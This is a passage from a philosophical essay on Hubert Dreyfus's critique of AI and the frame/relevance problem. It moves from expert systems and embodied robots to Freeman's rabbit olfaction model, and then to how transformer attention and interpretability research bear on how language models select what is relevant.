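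But symbols and rules could still produce fast recognition. In 1973 William Chase and Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master replaced about sixteen pieces correctly and a beginner about four, but when the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly any better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have stored thousands of familiar patterns, which can bring suitable moves to mind. Their account uses stored representations to explain why the right move "just pops" into a grandmaster's head, as Dreyfus put it. Neither experiment shows whether the brain matches patterns by rules or in some other way.

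The record of expert systems is mixed as well. MYCIN, a program from Stanford, recommended treatments for bacterial infections. In a test published in 1979, outside specialists judged its advice without knowing where it came from. They found 65 per cent of it acceptable, while the best score for a member of Stanford's own faculty was 62.5 per cent. So a rule-based program could match experts, at least when someone had already chosen the facts it would consider. Outside those limits, McCarthy pointed out, it could fail badly. For a patient with cholera, MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were up. McCarthy and Dreyfus could agree that the program lacked common sense, but McCarthy thought the remedy was to express common sense in logic, which Dreyfus thought was impossible.

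### A scorecard

As Martin and Williams observe, Dreyfus's case always combined claims about computers with claims about people. He was often right about how people think but wrong to infer that a machine must think the same way. It therefore helps to judge his forecasts, his diagnosis of why programs failed, and his claims about people separately.

| Kind of claim | What Dreyfus held | How it had fared by 2017 |
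|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion by 1967 was far too optimistic | Right, by thirty years |
| Forecast | Digital computers were near their limit in chess | Wrong within two years |
| Forecast | Cyc would not acquire general common sense from stored facts | Right |
| Diagnosis | Programs made of explicit facts and rules work where someone has fixed in advance what can matter, and fail elsewhere | Well supported by MYCIN and Cyc |
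| Diagnosis | Chess programs failed because they could not zero in on good moves as people do | Right about the early programs, but Deep Blue won mainly by searching faster |
| Claim about people | Experts often see what matters without working through the alternatives | Well supported in chess |
| Claim about people | Experts do not follow rules unconsciously either | Unsettled |

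## Can a robot with a body avoid the problem?

Having a body does not by itself help a machine find what is relevant. Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute designed in the late 1960s, could move from room to room, but it ran on symbolic AI. *Naturalizing Dasein. Aporias of the Neo-Heideggerian Approach in Cognitive Science* (Masís, 2014) describes how Shakey converted television pictures into sentences of logic about doors, walls and objects, passed these to a planning program, and turned the plan into commands for its motors. Such a robot has to keep its sentences up to date, so it faces the frame problem whenever it acts.

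In the mid-1980s researchers at MIT began to build machines without a store of sentences, and some of them drew on Heidegger. Dreyfus had a part in this. The AI laboratory had been hostile to him under Minsky, but in March 1986 a new director let graduate students invite him to give a talk, "Why AI Researchers Should Study *Being and Time*", named after Heidegger's main book. In his 2007 paper Dreyfus wrote that he thought each attempt had left something out. This led him to argue at length for claim B, that no system of representations can capture relevance, and claim C, that only a being with a body, needs and a culture like ours can judge relevance as we do.

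### Robots without a stored model

Rodney Brooks, who worked at the same laboratory, built robots that kept no description of their surroundings, reasoning that "the best model of the world is the world itself". A robot that reads its sensors afresh at every moment has no stored facts to go out of date. If someone puts a chair in its path, it detects the chair and goes round it, without working out which stored facts are now false.

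Wheeler's simple example of how well this can work is Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket looking for a mate. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer to a sound, so she can reach a singing male by turning towards that side. Two nerve cells link her ears to her movements, and their timing matches the rhythm of her own species' song. Other sounds don't make her move, so she never has to work out whether they are relevant.

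Dreyfus called Brooks's approach an important advance but thought that it sidestepped the relevance problem. The robots responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings, whatever the situation, and they did not learn. The mechanism that leads a female cricket to a singing male has the same limitation. It will lead her to him even if he is next to a spider, because only the song can affect it. Evolution has fixed what the mechanism can respond to, much as Winograd fixed what could be relevant in the blocks world.

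Brooks and Dennett then set out to build a humanoid robot called Cog, which was meant to speak, handle objects and protect itself. By 2007 Cog was in a museum, and Dreyfus wrote that it had achieved none of its goals. Dennett told him that progress had merely been slower than expected, and blamed a shortage of graduate students. Dreyfus blamed the assumption that human intelligence is insect intelligence with more added. One abandoned project isn't enough to show which explanation is right, though Brooks himself had written in 1997 that "perhaps at this point we simply do not get it," and had wondered whether biological systems had some property that robots lacked.

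### Pengi

Phil Agre and David Chapman took more from Heidegger than Brooks had. Their program, Pengi, controlled the player in a video game where the player and penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. A symbolic program would have given every block a name and a position. Pengi used what Agre called deictic representations, which pick out an object by its role in what the player is doing, such as "the block the player is about to kick". Different blocks can fill that role at different moments, and the program treats them all alike.

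Dreyfus admitted that Agre had understood something he had missed. Dreyfus had thought of readiness-to-hand as belonging to a class of objects, namely tools, but he now concluded that a hammer lying in a drawer is not really ready-to-hand. People absorbed in a task respond to possibilities, such as hammering or going out, and someone on the way out of a room does not experience the door as an object.

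But Pengi's designers had fixed the possible roles in advance and written rules for responding to them. When a block with a certain role came close, a rule made the player kick it. The program couldn't acquire a new role or learn from a lost game that an old one mattered less. Pengi's world was still a micro-world, with a fixed set of roles instead of a fixed set of shapes and colours.

### Representations made for action

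Dreyfus wrote the 2007 paper as a review of a book by the philosopher Michael Wheeler. In another review of the book, *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, Welchman (2008) places Wheeler between those who explain the mind by rules and sentence-like symbols and those who want to do without representations. Wheeler wants to keep representations, but only modest ones tied to a particular task, which he calls action-oriented.

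Wheeler's example is a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and his colleagues built in the early 1990s to reach a light without hitting anything. Its main eye, modelled partly on a fly's, detects only motion, so it is blind while the robot stands still. As the robot moves, the edges of obstacles shift across its view, and it uses these shifts to make a temporary map of directions to avoid. It then moves in the direction that comes closest to the light while missing every obstacle, and builds a new map. It does not record the shape or absolute position of anything, so a table leg appears in the map only as a direction to avoid.

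Dreyfus objected that a machine with many such representations must still select the relevant one. For a robot heading towards a light, a table leg is something to avoid, but for a robot that has to drag the table, it is something to grip. A robot that could do both jobs would need two representations of the same leg and a way to select the right one. Dreyfus complained that Wheeler offered no solution in his book and ended it by asking readers to trust his informed intuitions.

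### The case against representations

Dreyfus concluded that "all representational states are part of the problem." Wheeler reconstructs the main argument for this as a regress like the regress of contexts. An ordinary representation has no built-in context, so something else has to determine whether it is relevant now. If that something is another representation of the same kind, its relevance has to be determined in turn.

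Salay's *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI* illustrates the extra step with traffic lights. Red means stop, but not when a police officer at the scene of an accident is waving cars through. A driver who first looked up the meaning of red would then have to decide whether it applied at this junction today.

Dreyfus wanted to prevent the regress from starting. Following Merleau-Ponty, he held that what people learn from experience changes how things look to them and is not stored as facts. To someone who has lived in a city for years, the right street simply looks like the way to go. If a response turns out badly, the person learns to see finer differences between situations.

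Dreyfus also thought that skilled people don't need a representation of their goal. They feel a tension when something is wrong and act to reduce it. He compared this to a pilot who hears a radio beacon's signal only when the plane strays off course, and who corrects until the signal stops. But the pilot can do this without a map only because someone has put the beacon in the right place, and Dreyfus still had to explain what plays the beacon's role in the brain.

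### What a carrot means to a rabbit

He found his answer in the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who recorded electrical activity in the brains of alert, moving rabbits. Freeman's account of smell, as Dreyfus presents it, goes like this:

1. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it comes upon food, and a frightened one until it finds somewhere to hide. Its need drives the search.
2. When it finds what it needs, connections grow stronger between neurons that were active together in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. The better the find satisfies the need, the more they strengthen.
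3. The next time the rabbit is hungry and meets a similar smell, the whole bulb becomes active. Every neuron takes part, and the information lies in the pattern across the bulb, so there is no small group of cells that acts as a carrot detector.
4. This activity moves towards a stable pattern, as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. The stable pattern is an attractor, and the states that lead to it are its basin. The bulb has one basin for each class of smell that the rabbit has learned.
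5. Moving into a basin makes the rabbit ready to act, for example to eat the carrot. The smell has then done its work, and the activity it set off in the bulb disappears. If the action goes badly, the brain jumps to another attractor, and the rabbit may carry the carrot away instead.
6. The whole landscape of basins collapses and forms again with each sniff. When the rabbit learns that a new smell matters, a new basin appears and all the others shift a little.

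The last step differs most from a database, where each item has its own address and adding one doesn't change the others. In the rabbit, each lesson slightly changes the effect of every earlier one. Dreyfus thought that the bulb therefore stores significance without representing facts. It has no entry for "carrots are edible" that the brain must find and apply. The smell of a carrot puts a hungry rabbit directly into a state of readiness to eat, and that state reflects all its past experience with carrots.

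Freeman concluded that the patterns reflect what a smell means to the animal and are not labels for smells. Salay reports that the pattern for a smell stayed constant for only a few days, even when the experimenter kept the smell and the conditions the same. Freeman also could not match the patterns to the signals coming from the nose.

Dreyfus acknowledged two of the model's gaps in his notes. Freeman did not claim to know in detail how stronger connections produce an attractor. The model also doesn't explain how the rabbit gets to the carrot and eats it. For that, Dreyfus suggested adding reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from repeated trials which movements to make and how much reward to expect. If the expected reward suddenly drops, perhaps because the carrot is out of reach, the brain could switch to another attractor.

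Reinforcement learning is a standard technique in AI, and Freeman had already programmed his model on a digital computer. Dreyfus did not think this contradicted his critique, because the numbers in such a program represent brain states, not objects such as carrots. By 2007 he no longer directed his argument at digital computers as such. He thought a program that simulated a brain in this way might be a step towards a truly Heideggerian AI.

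### Is the pattern a representation?

Freeman's recordings are evidence against the idea that a memory is a fixed record of a thing, but that is not enough to establish claim B. A pattern that arises when a hungry rabbit smells a carrot, and that leads it to eat, may well stand for food, even if it also reflects the rabbit's history and hunger. The pattern changes every few days, but that does not rule this out. If a shop changed the codes for its goods every week, the codes would still stand for the goods as long as the tills were updated to match.

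Salay argues that Dreyfus's regress rules out only systems that assign meanings to neutral facts from outside a situation. Some researchers count a neural network's connection strengths, together with the machine's body and its interactions with the world, as representations, and the regress doesn't apply to these. She adds that even if thinking grows out of skills that involve no representations, thinking itself may still use them. Similarly, dancing grows out of movement, but a dance can follow a piece of music, while movement in general doesn't.

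Franceschini's robot is a more direct counterexample. It uses representations but avoids the regress, because its design already determines what they are for. Wheeler concludes that the regress comes from trying to identify the context by representing it, and that representations used for other purposes don't cause it. This seems right, and it means that claim B is too strong. Dreyfus gave good reasons to doubt that a machine can begin with neutral facts and add their relevance afterwards, but he did not show that representations can play no part in finding what is relevant.

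### Windows and chalk marks

Dreyfus illustrated his own view with a classroom. Teachers learn to ignore most of the room, including the chalk dust in the corners and the chalk marks on the desks, but they attend to the marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, they feel drawn to open the windows. They take for granted that writing on the board doesn't affect the windows, even if they write "open windows". In general, he wrote, we respond only to changes that have proved significant in the past, and then we treat everything else as unchanged, except what our familiarity with the world suggests we should check.

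This describes a teacher in a familiar room well. In practice it is the sleeping dog strategy, except that experience, rather than a programmer, determines what needs checking.

Dreyfus recognised that the problem returns when the context changes, since something outside the present task may suddenly matter. He drew on Merleau-Ponty's idea of a summons, in which things at the edge of our attention pull at us, as the front of a house draws us to walk round and see the back. Dreyfus thought that situations that have been relevant before similarly remain at the margin of the present one and can draw our attention. He suggested that in the brain this might correspond to the influence of neighbouring basins on the active one.

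But suppose that a child with asthma joins the class. The chalk dust in the corners now matters. A teacher who has never taught a child with asthma may still think of it, by connecting something she once heard about the illness with something she knows about the room. The dust never mattered before, so she can't have learned from experience to respond to it. Freeman's model can deal with a new carrot that smells much like the old ones, because the ball reaches the bottom from anywhere in the bowl. But it doesn't explain how the teacher connects two things that she has never had reason to connect.

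Dreyfus also saw this difficulty. Returning to the racing bet, he wrote that the ability to recognise that an unexpected fact is relevant seems magical, but is no longer a mystery once we see that people experience relevance directly. In a longer version of the paper, he added that our familiarity with the world lets us "step back and figure out what is relevant and how". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he does not explain how anyone figures this out. The objection is fair, since Dreyfus describes what it is like to find an unfamiliar fact relevant but not what makes it possible.

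Wheeler, in *Naturalizing Dasein and other (Alleged) Heresies*, finds the same gap in Dreyfus's use of Freeman. Dreyfus does not make clear whether a shift of attention reshapes the landscape of attractor basins or the reverse. If attention shifts first, the model does not explain why it shifted to the right thing. If the landscape changes first, it does not explain why the relevant attractor won out of all those that had mattered in the past.

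### Within a context and across contexts

In his own answer, Wheeler divides the problem in two. A machine must act appropriately within a context, and it must also switch between contexts when nobody can list in advance every context it may meet. He thinks special-purpose mechanisms like the cricket's can solve the problem within a context. They do not need to identify their context, because they work only in the one that suits them.

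One of Wheeler's examples is a robot designed by simulated evolution to approach a triangle but not a rectangle. It had two light sensors, placed so that the sloping side of the triangle produced a low reading in one and a high reading in the other. The robot drove straight ahead when it got this pair of readings and otherwise turned on the spot. The edge of the rectangle occasionally produced the same pair, but the readings changed as the robot came closer, and it turned away. It used no map or plan. Wheeler concedes that it would presumably go wrong in a room with other sloping edges. The mechanism finds what is relevant as long as the room contains only what its design allowed for, which is close to what Dreyfus had said about Brooks.

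To explain switching between contexts, Wheeler appeals to systems whose parts continually change one another's roles. One example is the GasNet, an artificial neural network in which a simulated gas spreads from some units and changes how groups of other units respond. GasNets' designers had used them for simple homing and discrimination tasks, and Wheeler called the evidence that they could do more "far from decisive". He later conceded that flexibility alone does not make a system change in the relevant way, and that the explanation "remains radically unfinished".

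According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed another arrangement, in which many specialised processes look for what is relevant at the same time and a shared state combines what they contribute. This divides the search, but each process still needs a way to do its part. The proposal does not require a body like ours.

### Someone else's bed

In *Context-switching and responsiveness to real relevance*, Rietveld rejects Wheeler's division because he thinks things are really relevant only in view of a person's whole situation. His evidence comes from utilization behaviour, a condition that can follow damage to the frontal lobes. Patients use familiar objects whenever they see them. A patient may put on a pair of glasses although his eyesight is fine, or start to undress when he sees a bed in someone else's house. Each action is technically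 correct but makes no sense in the circumstances, and the patients do not seem troubled by this.

Rietveld proposes that healthy people respond to a whole field of possible actions, ordered by their concerns. Someone typing is already slightly ready to reach for the cup of coffee beside the keyboard, and how ready depends on what matters to them at that moment. He uses another of Freeman's ideas, preafference, to explain how the brain could do this. Brain activity connected with an animal's needs and intentions prepares its senses before a stimulus arrives. For example, when a male animal has just eaten and is ready to mate, its brain becomes less sensitive to the smell of food and more sensitive to the smell of females. Rietveld suggests that the patients' injuries disrupt this preparation, along with the control that normally holds back responses to whatever is in view.

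This account of how needs direct attention is better than Dreyfus's, and it supports the part of claim C about people. Rietveld warns, though, against drawing simple conclusions about healthy people from patients. This kind of preparation works for smells and objects whose importance the animal already knows, so it would not help the teacher with the chalk dust. It also does not show that a machine needs feelings, since an engineer could make a robot's sensors more sensitive to whatever its current task required.

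Wheeler replies that the patients' special-purpose mechanisms may be faulty, or may have lost contact with the processes that normally prepare them. But he admits that Rietveld has found a real danger in his position. If the context of making a bed has to include whose bed it is, it may have to keep expanding until it includes everything the person knows. Wheeler accepts that he needs a theory of how the mind sets the boundaries of a context. Dreyfus had raised the same difficulty in 1972 with the regress of contexts, and neither side had solved it.

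### A body very much like ours

Dreyfus ended his paper by describing an obstacle that would remain even if Freeman's model were correct. A rabbit's brain picks out what matters to rabbits, whereas what matters to us depends on our needs, the size of our bodies, the way we move, and how we understand ourselves as individuals and as members of a culture. He concluded that programmers would have to add "a model of a body very much like ours", with our desires, pleasures, pains and cultural background. Without it, the simulated brain could not learn what counts as significant in a human world. He thought computers containing such detailed models of human bodies and brains "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

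He gave no argument for that last prediction, and the requirement is open to doubt. Although significance depends on a creature's needs, it doesn't follow that only a creature with the same needs can recognise it. A vet can tell what matters to a rabbit, and Freeman learned a good deal about this by recording from rabbits' brains. The vet has a body and needs of her own, so the example leaves open whether a machine with neither could do the same, but it shows that the body and needs don't have to be very similar to the rabbit's.

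Dreyfus also made his claim easier to test by tying it to behavior. Besides saying that things would not matter to a machine as they matter to us, he wrote that it would need our kind of body and motivations to "learn to act intelligently in our world". If a machine without them learned to do that, claim C, as he stated it here, would be false, regardless of what the machine felt.

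## How do neural networks select what is relevant?

Dreyfus had argued before 2007 that a machine would need a body like ours. He and his brother Stuart said so in a 1988 essay on artificial neural networks, which they otherwise welcomed. Such a network has many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The network learns its task from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. A training procedure runs the examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Language models are networks of this kind, so the brothers' argument applies to them too.

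### What the brothers welcomed

Neural networks are about as old as symbolic AI. By 1956 Frank Rosenblatt had trained one, which he called a perceptron, to sort simple patterns into classes. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988), in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, trace the decline of neural network research to a 1969 book in which Minsky and Papert proved that a network with one layer of adjustable weights is too inefficient to be practical for some tasks, such as telling whether a picture contains an odd or even number of points. The proofs did not cover networks with more layers, but most researchers assumed that the whole approach was finished. Interest revived in the 1980s, once researchers could train networks with several layers.

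Newell and Simon had defended symbolic AI partly on the ground that nobody had another explanation of intelligence. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had suggested in *Mind over Machine* that the brain might store holograms of past situations, but Hubert later admitted that this idea was unconvincing. The revival of neural networks gave the brothers a better explanation. Experience changes a network's weights, and a similar input then produces a similar output, although the network has stored no record of the earlier case. In a later article, Hubert Dreyfus wrote that networks have "crucial structural features" of skill as Merleau-Ponty described it, in which we keep what we have learned as a readiness to respond.

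Networks also seemed to work without a theory of their subject. One of them, NETtalk, learned to read English aloud. It trained on strings of seven characters, each paired with the correct pronunciation of the middle one. At first it produced noise, but after many hours of training it produced speech that listeners could follow. Researchers examined the units between input and output and found no features of the text that the network picked out consistently when training began from different random weights. Dreyfus took this as evidence that a skill does not have to be based on a theory.

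In 1988 Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that a trained network could not have found the real structure of its subject, because one more correction would change what its units responded to. Hubert Dreyfus withdrew this argument in 1992 because he realized that a network that had found the right features would need no more corrections.

### The generalisation argument

A network is useful only if it also responds well to inputs that were not among its examples. It generalises when it treats a new input like earlier examples of the same type. The Dreyfus brothers asked what makes two inputs the same type. The series 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, because each number is double the last, or with 14, because the steps grow by two. Most people choose 16, since they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A network that chose 14 would also have generalised, but not in the way most people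 do.

In 1992 Dreyfus illustrated the point with a story, probably untrue, about the American army. In the story, researchers trained a network to pick out photographs of a forest with tanks in it. The network also did well on photographs it had not seen before, but it failed on a new set taken later. The original pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions and finds no original report. Another article from 1992, which *Detecting Tanks* quotes, tells the story in nearly the same words but calls it a "legend". The mistake is possible, though. In 2016 researchers deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people would notice.

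The fullest version of the argument is in Dreyfus (1996), *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*. Together with the two earlier texts, it comes to this:

1. Everything is similar to everything else in indefinitely many ways, so any set of examples fits many generalisations.
2. To find its way about in our world, a network must treat as similar the situations that people treat as similar.
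3. The examples alone cannot lead it there, so something else must rule out the other generalisations.
4. A designer can do this by building a network that can find only certain generalisations. It will then show the designer's understanding of one context, but it will not adapt to others.
5. In people, the body does it. The structure of the brain limits the possible responses. The size and movements of the body determine what a person meets early and often, such as things within reach. The body also determines what feels like success.
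6. A network without such a body is therefore very unlikely to generalise as people do.

Dreyfus became more confident of this conclusion over time. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart wrote that "perhaps" a network must share the brain's size and architecture, and added that a network that learned from its own experience would have to share our needs, desires and emotions. By 1996 Dreyfus thought the odds against a network without a body were "overwhelming".

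The first three steps of this argument are sound, and make the same point as Goodman's puzzle about emeralds that are green or grue. Step 4 is weaker, because a network's general design and training can favour some generalisations without anyone having chosen them for a particular context. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an experiment in which researchers trained language models only on sentences where the verb stood right next to its subject. Two rules fit such sentences equally well: make the verb agree with its subject, or make it agree with the nearest noun. When given new sentences with many words between subject and verb, the models still followed the first rule, as English speakers do. Grammar is only a small part of what people find similar, but in this case networks without bodies generalised as people do.

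The last step also goes too far. Even if bodies explain why people generalise alike, something else might lead a machine to the same generalisations. Dreyfus did not consider how much a machine could learn from enormous numbers of examples written by people with such bodies. He had made a similar omission about chess, where he considered the rules that experts could state but not the record of their games.

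### Learning relevance by counting

In 1992 Dreyfus also asked whether a machine could learn directly which features of a situation matter. In his example, a baseball manager with a computer full of statistics replaces batter A with batter B late in a game, and B hits a home run. The team's owner complains that B has the lower average. The manager points out that B does better in day games, and this is one. The owner answers that B does worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher is left-handed. More statistics will not end the argument, because the two men disagree about which ones apply. Dreyfus called this problem the circularity of relevance, and it is much like the regress of contexts.

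One program of the time, by David Chapman and Leslie Kaelbling, began by treating every feature as irrelevant. It kept a tally for each feature and declared the feature relevant if results differed when it was present. Dreyfus thought the brain probably did something vaguely similar, but he saw three obstacles for a computer. Some features matter only in combination, and thirty features that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations. A feature can also matter in one situation and not in another, which multiplies the number of tallies again. And if the original list left out something important, the program had no way to add it. These are good objections to keeping a separate tally for every case, which a language model does not do.

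### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models use a type of network called a transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long. At this stage the word "pen" has the same vector whether the text is about a toddler or a spy. The rest of the network changes each vector based on the other tokens.

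A transformer network selects what is relevant mainly through attention, which weights pieces of the input by learned scores before combining them. For each token, the network computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what sort of information would be useful at that position, the key describes what sort the token contains, and the value is the information itself. To get a score, the network multiplies the query of one token by the key of another, number by number, and adds up the results.

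Millière and Buckner use the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which "it" refers to the class. Suppose that the vectors had only two numbers each, that the query for "it" was (1, 2), and that the network had to consider only three earlier words. With these invented keys, the calculation is:

| Word | Key | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
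| class | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| student | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| chose | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The score for "class" is 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, here 11.11. The weights therefore always add up to 1.

Finally, the network multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds the results. Suppose the first number in a value stood for things one can study and the second for people, so that "class" had the value (1, 0), "student" (0, 1) and "chose" (0, 0). The sum would be (0.67, 0.24), and the network would add it to the vector for "it". That vector would now carry information mostly about something one can study. In a real model, no one can say what most of the numbers mean.

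Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, gives the whole operation in its usual form:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values for all the tokens, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √dₖ stops the scores from growing merely because the vectors have more entries. The example above leaves this step out.

Chatbots predict each token from the tokens before it (*DySCO*, 2026), so when the network processes "it" in the example, the word "easy" is not yet available. The weights for "it" have to depend on earlier clues, such as the fact that people rarely call a student "it". The network can connect "easy" with the class afterwards, when it processes "easy". In Lenat's example about Mary and the dog in the window, by contrast, "smashed" and "wanted" both come before "it", so they can change the query for "it"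 and therefore the scores for "dog" and "window".

A transformer runs many such operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned weights for making queries, keys and values. One head may link verbs to their subjects while another links pronouns to nouns, and Shakeri describes each as having its own learned criterion of relevance. The heads are arranged in layers, with further processing in between, and each layer starts from the vectors the previous one produced. By the later layers, "pen" has a different vector in the nursery than in the spy film. The network uses the vector at the final position to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It then adds one token to the text and runs again.

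### Where the scores come from

The network learns to score "class" higher than "student" during training, without a programmer deciding it. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next token in a collection of text that is often trillions of words long. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give a high probability to "be". The training procedure compares each prediction with the word that came next and adjusts all the weights, including the ones that produce queries and keys. If a head draws on words that help the prediction, the adjustments strengthen its tendency to do so. In this training, a word is therefore relevant if it helps to predict what a person wrote next.

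The people who wrote the text had already done a great deal of selecting, so a network can learn much about what matters in life even though that standard sounds narrow. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, compares the message "your bicycle has been stolen" with a fifteen-second video of the theft. The video takes about twelve million bits to store and includes the thief's clothes and the colour of the bicycle. The message takes about two hundred bits and contains only what the owner most needs to know. Rothschild argues that this is why networks have learned to reason about many subjects from text but not from video alone. His explanation also fits the relevance problem, because a network trained on text starts with the facts that people thought worth mentioning, in the order they mentioned them.

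A network that has had only this training can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers, which place answers that address the question above those that miss the point. They also give it problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, and reinforce whatever led to a correct result. The network can then learn from its own attempts which facts in a problem were useful, even if no person has marked them.

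This last method is a form of reinforcement learning, and Dreyfus had foreseen the difficulty that someone has to write the rule that determines the reward. He knew of a program that had learned backgammon by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and he saw that in games the task itself supplies the rule. But he thought nobody could write one for everyday life, where we sense directly, from our needs and feelings, whether what we do is appropriate. Human rankings get round this because people can compare two answers using that sense without stating it as a rule.

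Language models therefore have a rough counterpart to each of the three ways Dreyfus thought the body guides generalisation. The transformer's design limits how the model can respond, human writing determines what appears often in its training data, and human rankings and checkable answers determine what counts as success. Dreyfus complained in 1992 that when a person chooses a network's examples, the person "is furnishing the intelligence". That is partly true of language models too, but their examples come from millions of people writing about nearly everything, so no single designer has fixed in advance what can matter.

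### Why attention is not a judgement of relevance

Despite the name, a large attention weight may not be a sign of relevance. Because the weights must add up to 1, a head cannot give every word a low weight, even when nothing in the text is useful. If all three words in the example had scored 0, each would have received a third. Models also often put a great deal of weight on the first token, whatever it is. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that explains this as a way of keeping the calculation numerically stable.

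A large attention weight also does not show, by itself, whether a model is using information or disregarding it. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined how models handled simple arithmetic problems with related but useless information added. Models gave that information much more attention when they got the answer wrong than when they got it right. But the paper notes that a model may also attend to a distractor to identify and disregard it.

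Attending to the right thing also does not guarantee that the model uses it correctly. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested whether fifteen models could tell if a letter in a sequence matched the one a set number of places back. When a model missed a match, its most important heads had usually attended to the right letter. Sharpening those heads' attention (in the example above, doubling every score would raise the weight of "class" from 0.67 to 0.87) hardly helped. Many other heads had mixed in information about the wrong letters, and removing this interference helped more.

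Researchers therefore have to change a head to learn what it contributes. Much of this work concerns retrieval heads, which copy words from earlier in the text. According to *DySCO*, they typically make up less than five per cent of a model's heads. Lin and colleagues looked for them by hiding a sentence in a long, irrelevant document and asking the model what the sentence said. They counted a head as a retrieval head if the word it weighted most was in the hidden sentence and was also the next word of the answer.

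In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 1,024 heads, about thirteen heads retrieved at any one step, but 238 did so at some point. The group changed quickly. On average, only 28 per cent of the heads that retrieved at either of two successive steps did so at both. When the researchers switched off the heads retrieving at each step, other heads began to retrieve but did not make up for the loss. With twenty switched off, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) collected pairs of responses by switching retrieval heads off, and training on these pairs improved the performance of four models on long texts.

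These experiments show that models have mechanisms for retrieving information from a long input. But finding a hidden sentence is easier than most problems of relevance, because the question usually resembles the sentence. In the racing example, the obituary of the jockey's mother may share no words with a question about who will win.

Other studies have examined how irrelevant text does harm. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) ran models on the same questions with and without irrelevant text in front. It identified "intrusion heads", which attended to the irrelevant text and gave less support to the correct answer. When the researchers replaced the output of these heads with their output from the run without the irrelevant text, the correct answer recovered, even though that text was still in the input. The recovery was larger than when they did the same to comparable heads.

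*Back to the Question* (2026) found something similar in a model that takes both pictures and text. When the researchers added irrelevant pictures, attention from the question's words to the relevant picture decreased. Blocking the connection from the irrelevant pictures to the question in only the middle layers corrected answers that the extra pictures had made wrong.

Sometimes the input competes with what the model learned in training. If a text mentions Sydney just before asking for the capital of Australia, the mention may make the model less likely to answer Canberra. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers traced this kind of effect to a small set of heads, and it searches for the smallest set whose removal would stop it. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) also cites evidence that particular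 heads can shift a model toward relying on the input or on its stored knowledge. Always ignoring the input would cause other errors, because sometimes the input is right and the stored knowledge is out of date.

In the experiments on intrusion heads and irrelevant pictures, the researchers knew beforehand which material was irrelevant and used that knowledge to decide what to replace or block. Their results show where in the network a distraction takes effect, but don't give models a general way to recognise one. Most of this work also uses small models with published weights, and the largest models may work differently.

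### How this differs from symbolic AI

A symbolic program had to retrieve facts from a store. Lenat's Cyc held millions of statements, and Dreyfus objected that every new one gave the program more to search. In a language model, what was learned in training is instead spread over the weights, and the same weights process every input. If the model learns that grief affects performance, nobody has to label that fact as relevant to horse racing, and the model does not search a list for it. The amount of computation needed to produce a token depends on the size of the network and the length of the input, not on how many facts the network has learned.

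This also avoids the tallies that worried Dreyfus in 1992. The network adjusts one set of weights on every example instead of keeping a separate record for each combination of features, so what it learns from a sentence about a jockey can change how it processes one about a violinist. It can also develop features that no designer listed.

Minsky's programs had to select a frame, such as the one for a birthday party, before they could interpret a candle. A transformer has no rule or separate step for recognising contexts. Suppose a story mentions a power cut, then a candle, then a knock at the door. In the first layer, the vector for "candle" can take in information from "power cut". In the next layer, the vector for "knock" can take in information from the changed vector for "candle". The context consists of these vectors, and each layer revises it. Shakeri writes that attention can "zero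 in" on relevant features without an endless series of rules for identifying contexts.

In 1992 Dreyfus wrote that the brain's internal state probably feeds back on incoming signals and so changes what seems relevant, but that nobody understood this well enough to guide AI research. In a transformer, the results of earlier layers similarly determine what later layers draw on. But within a single step, information moves only forward through the layers, and it can return to the first layer only as part of the text the model has written.

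The transformer also has its whole input available at once, so it does not have to select which sentences to read before processing them. It computes a score for every earlier token, including the irrelevant ones, much as R2D1, the robot in Dennett's story, considered every irrelevant consequence while the bomb ticked. But R2D1 had to deduce each consequence before rejecting it, whereas each score takes only one short calculation, and the hardware can do huge numbers of these at once.

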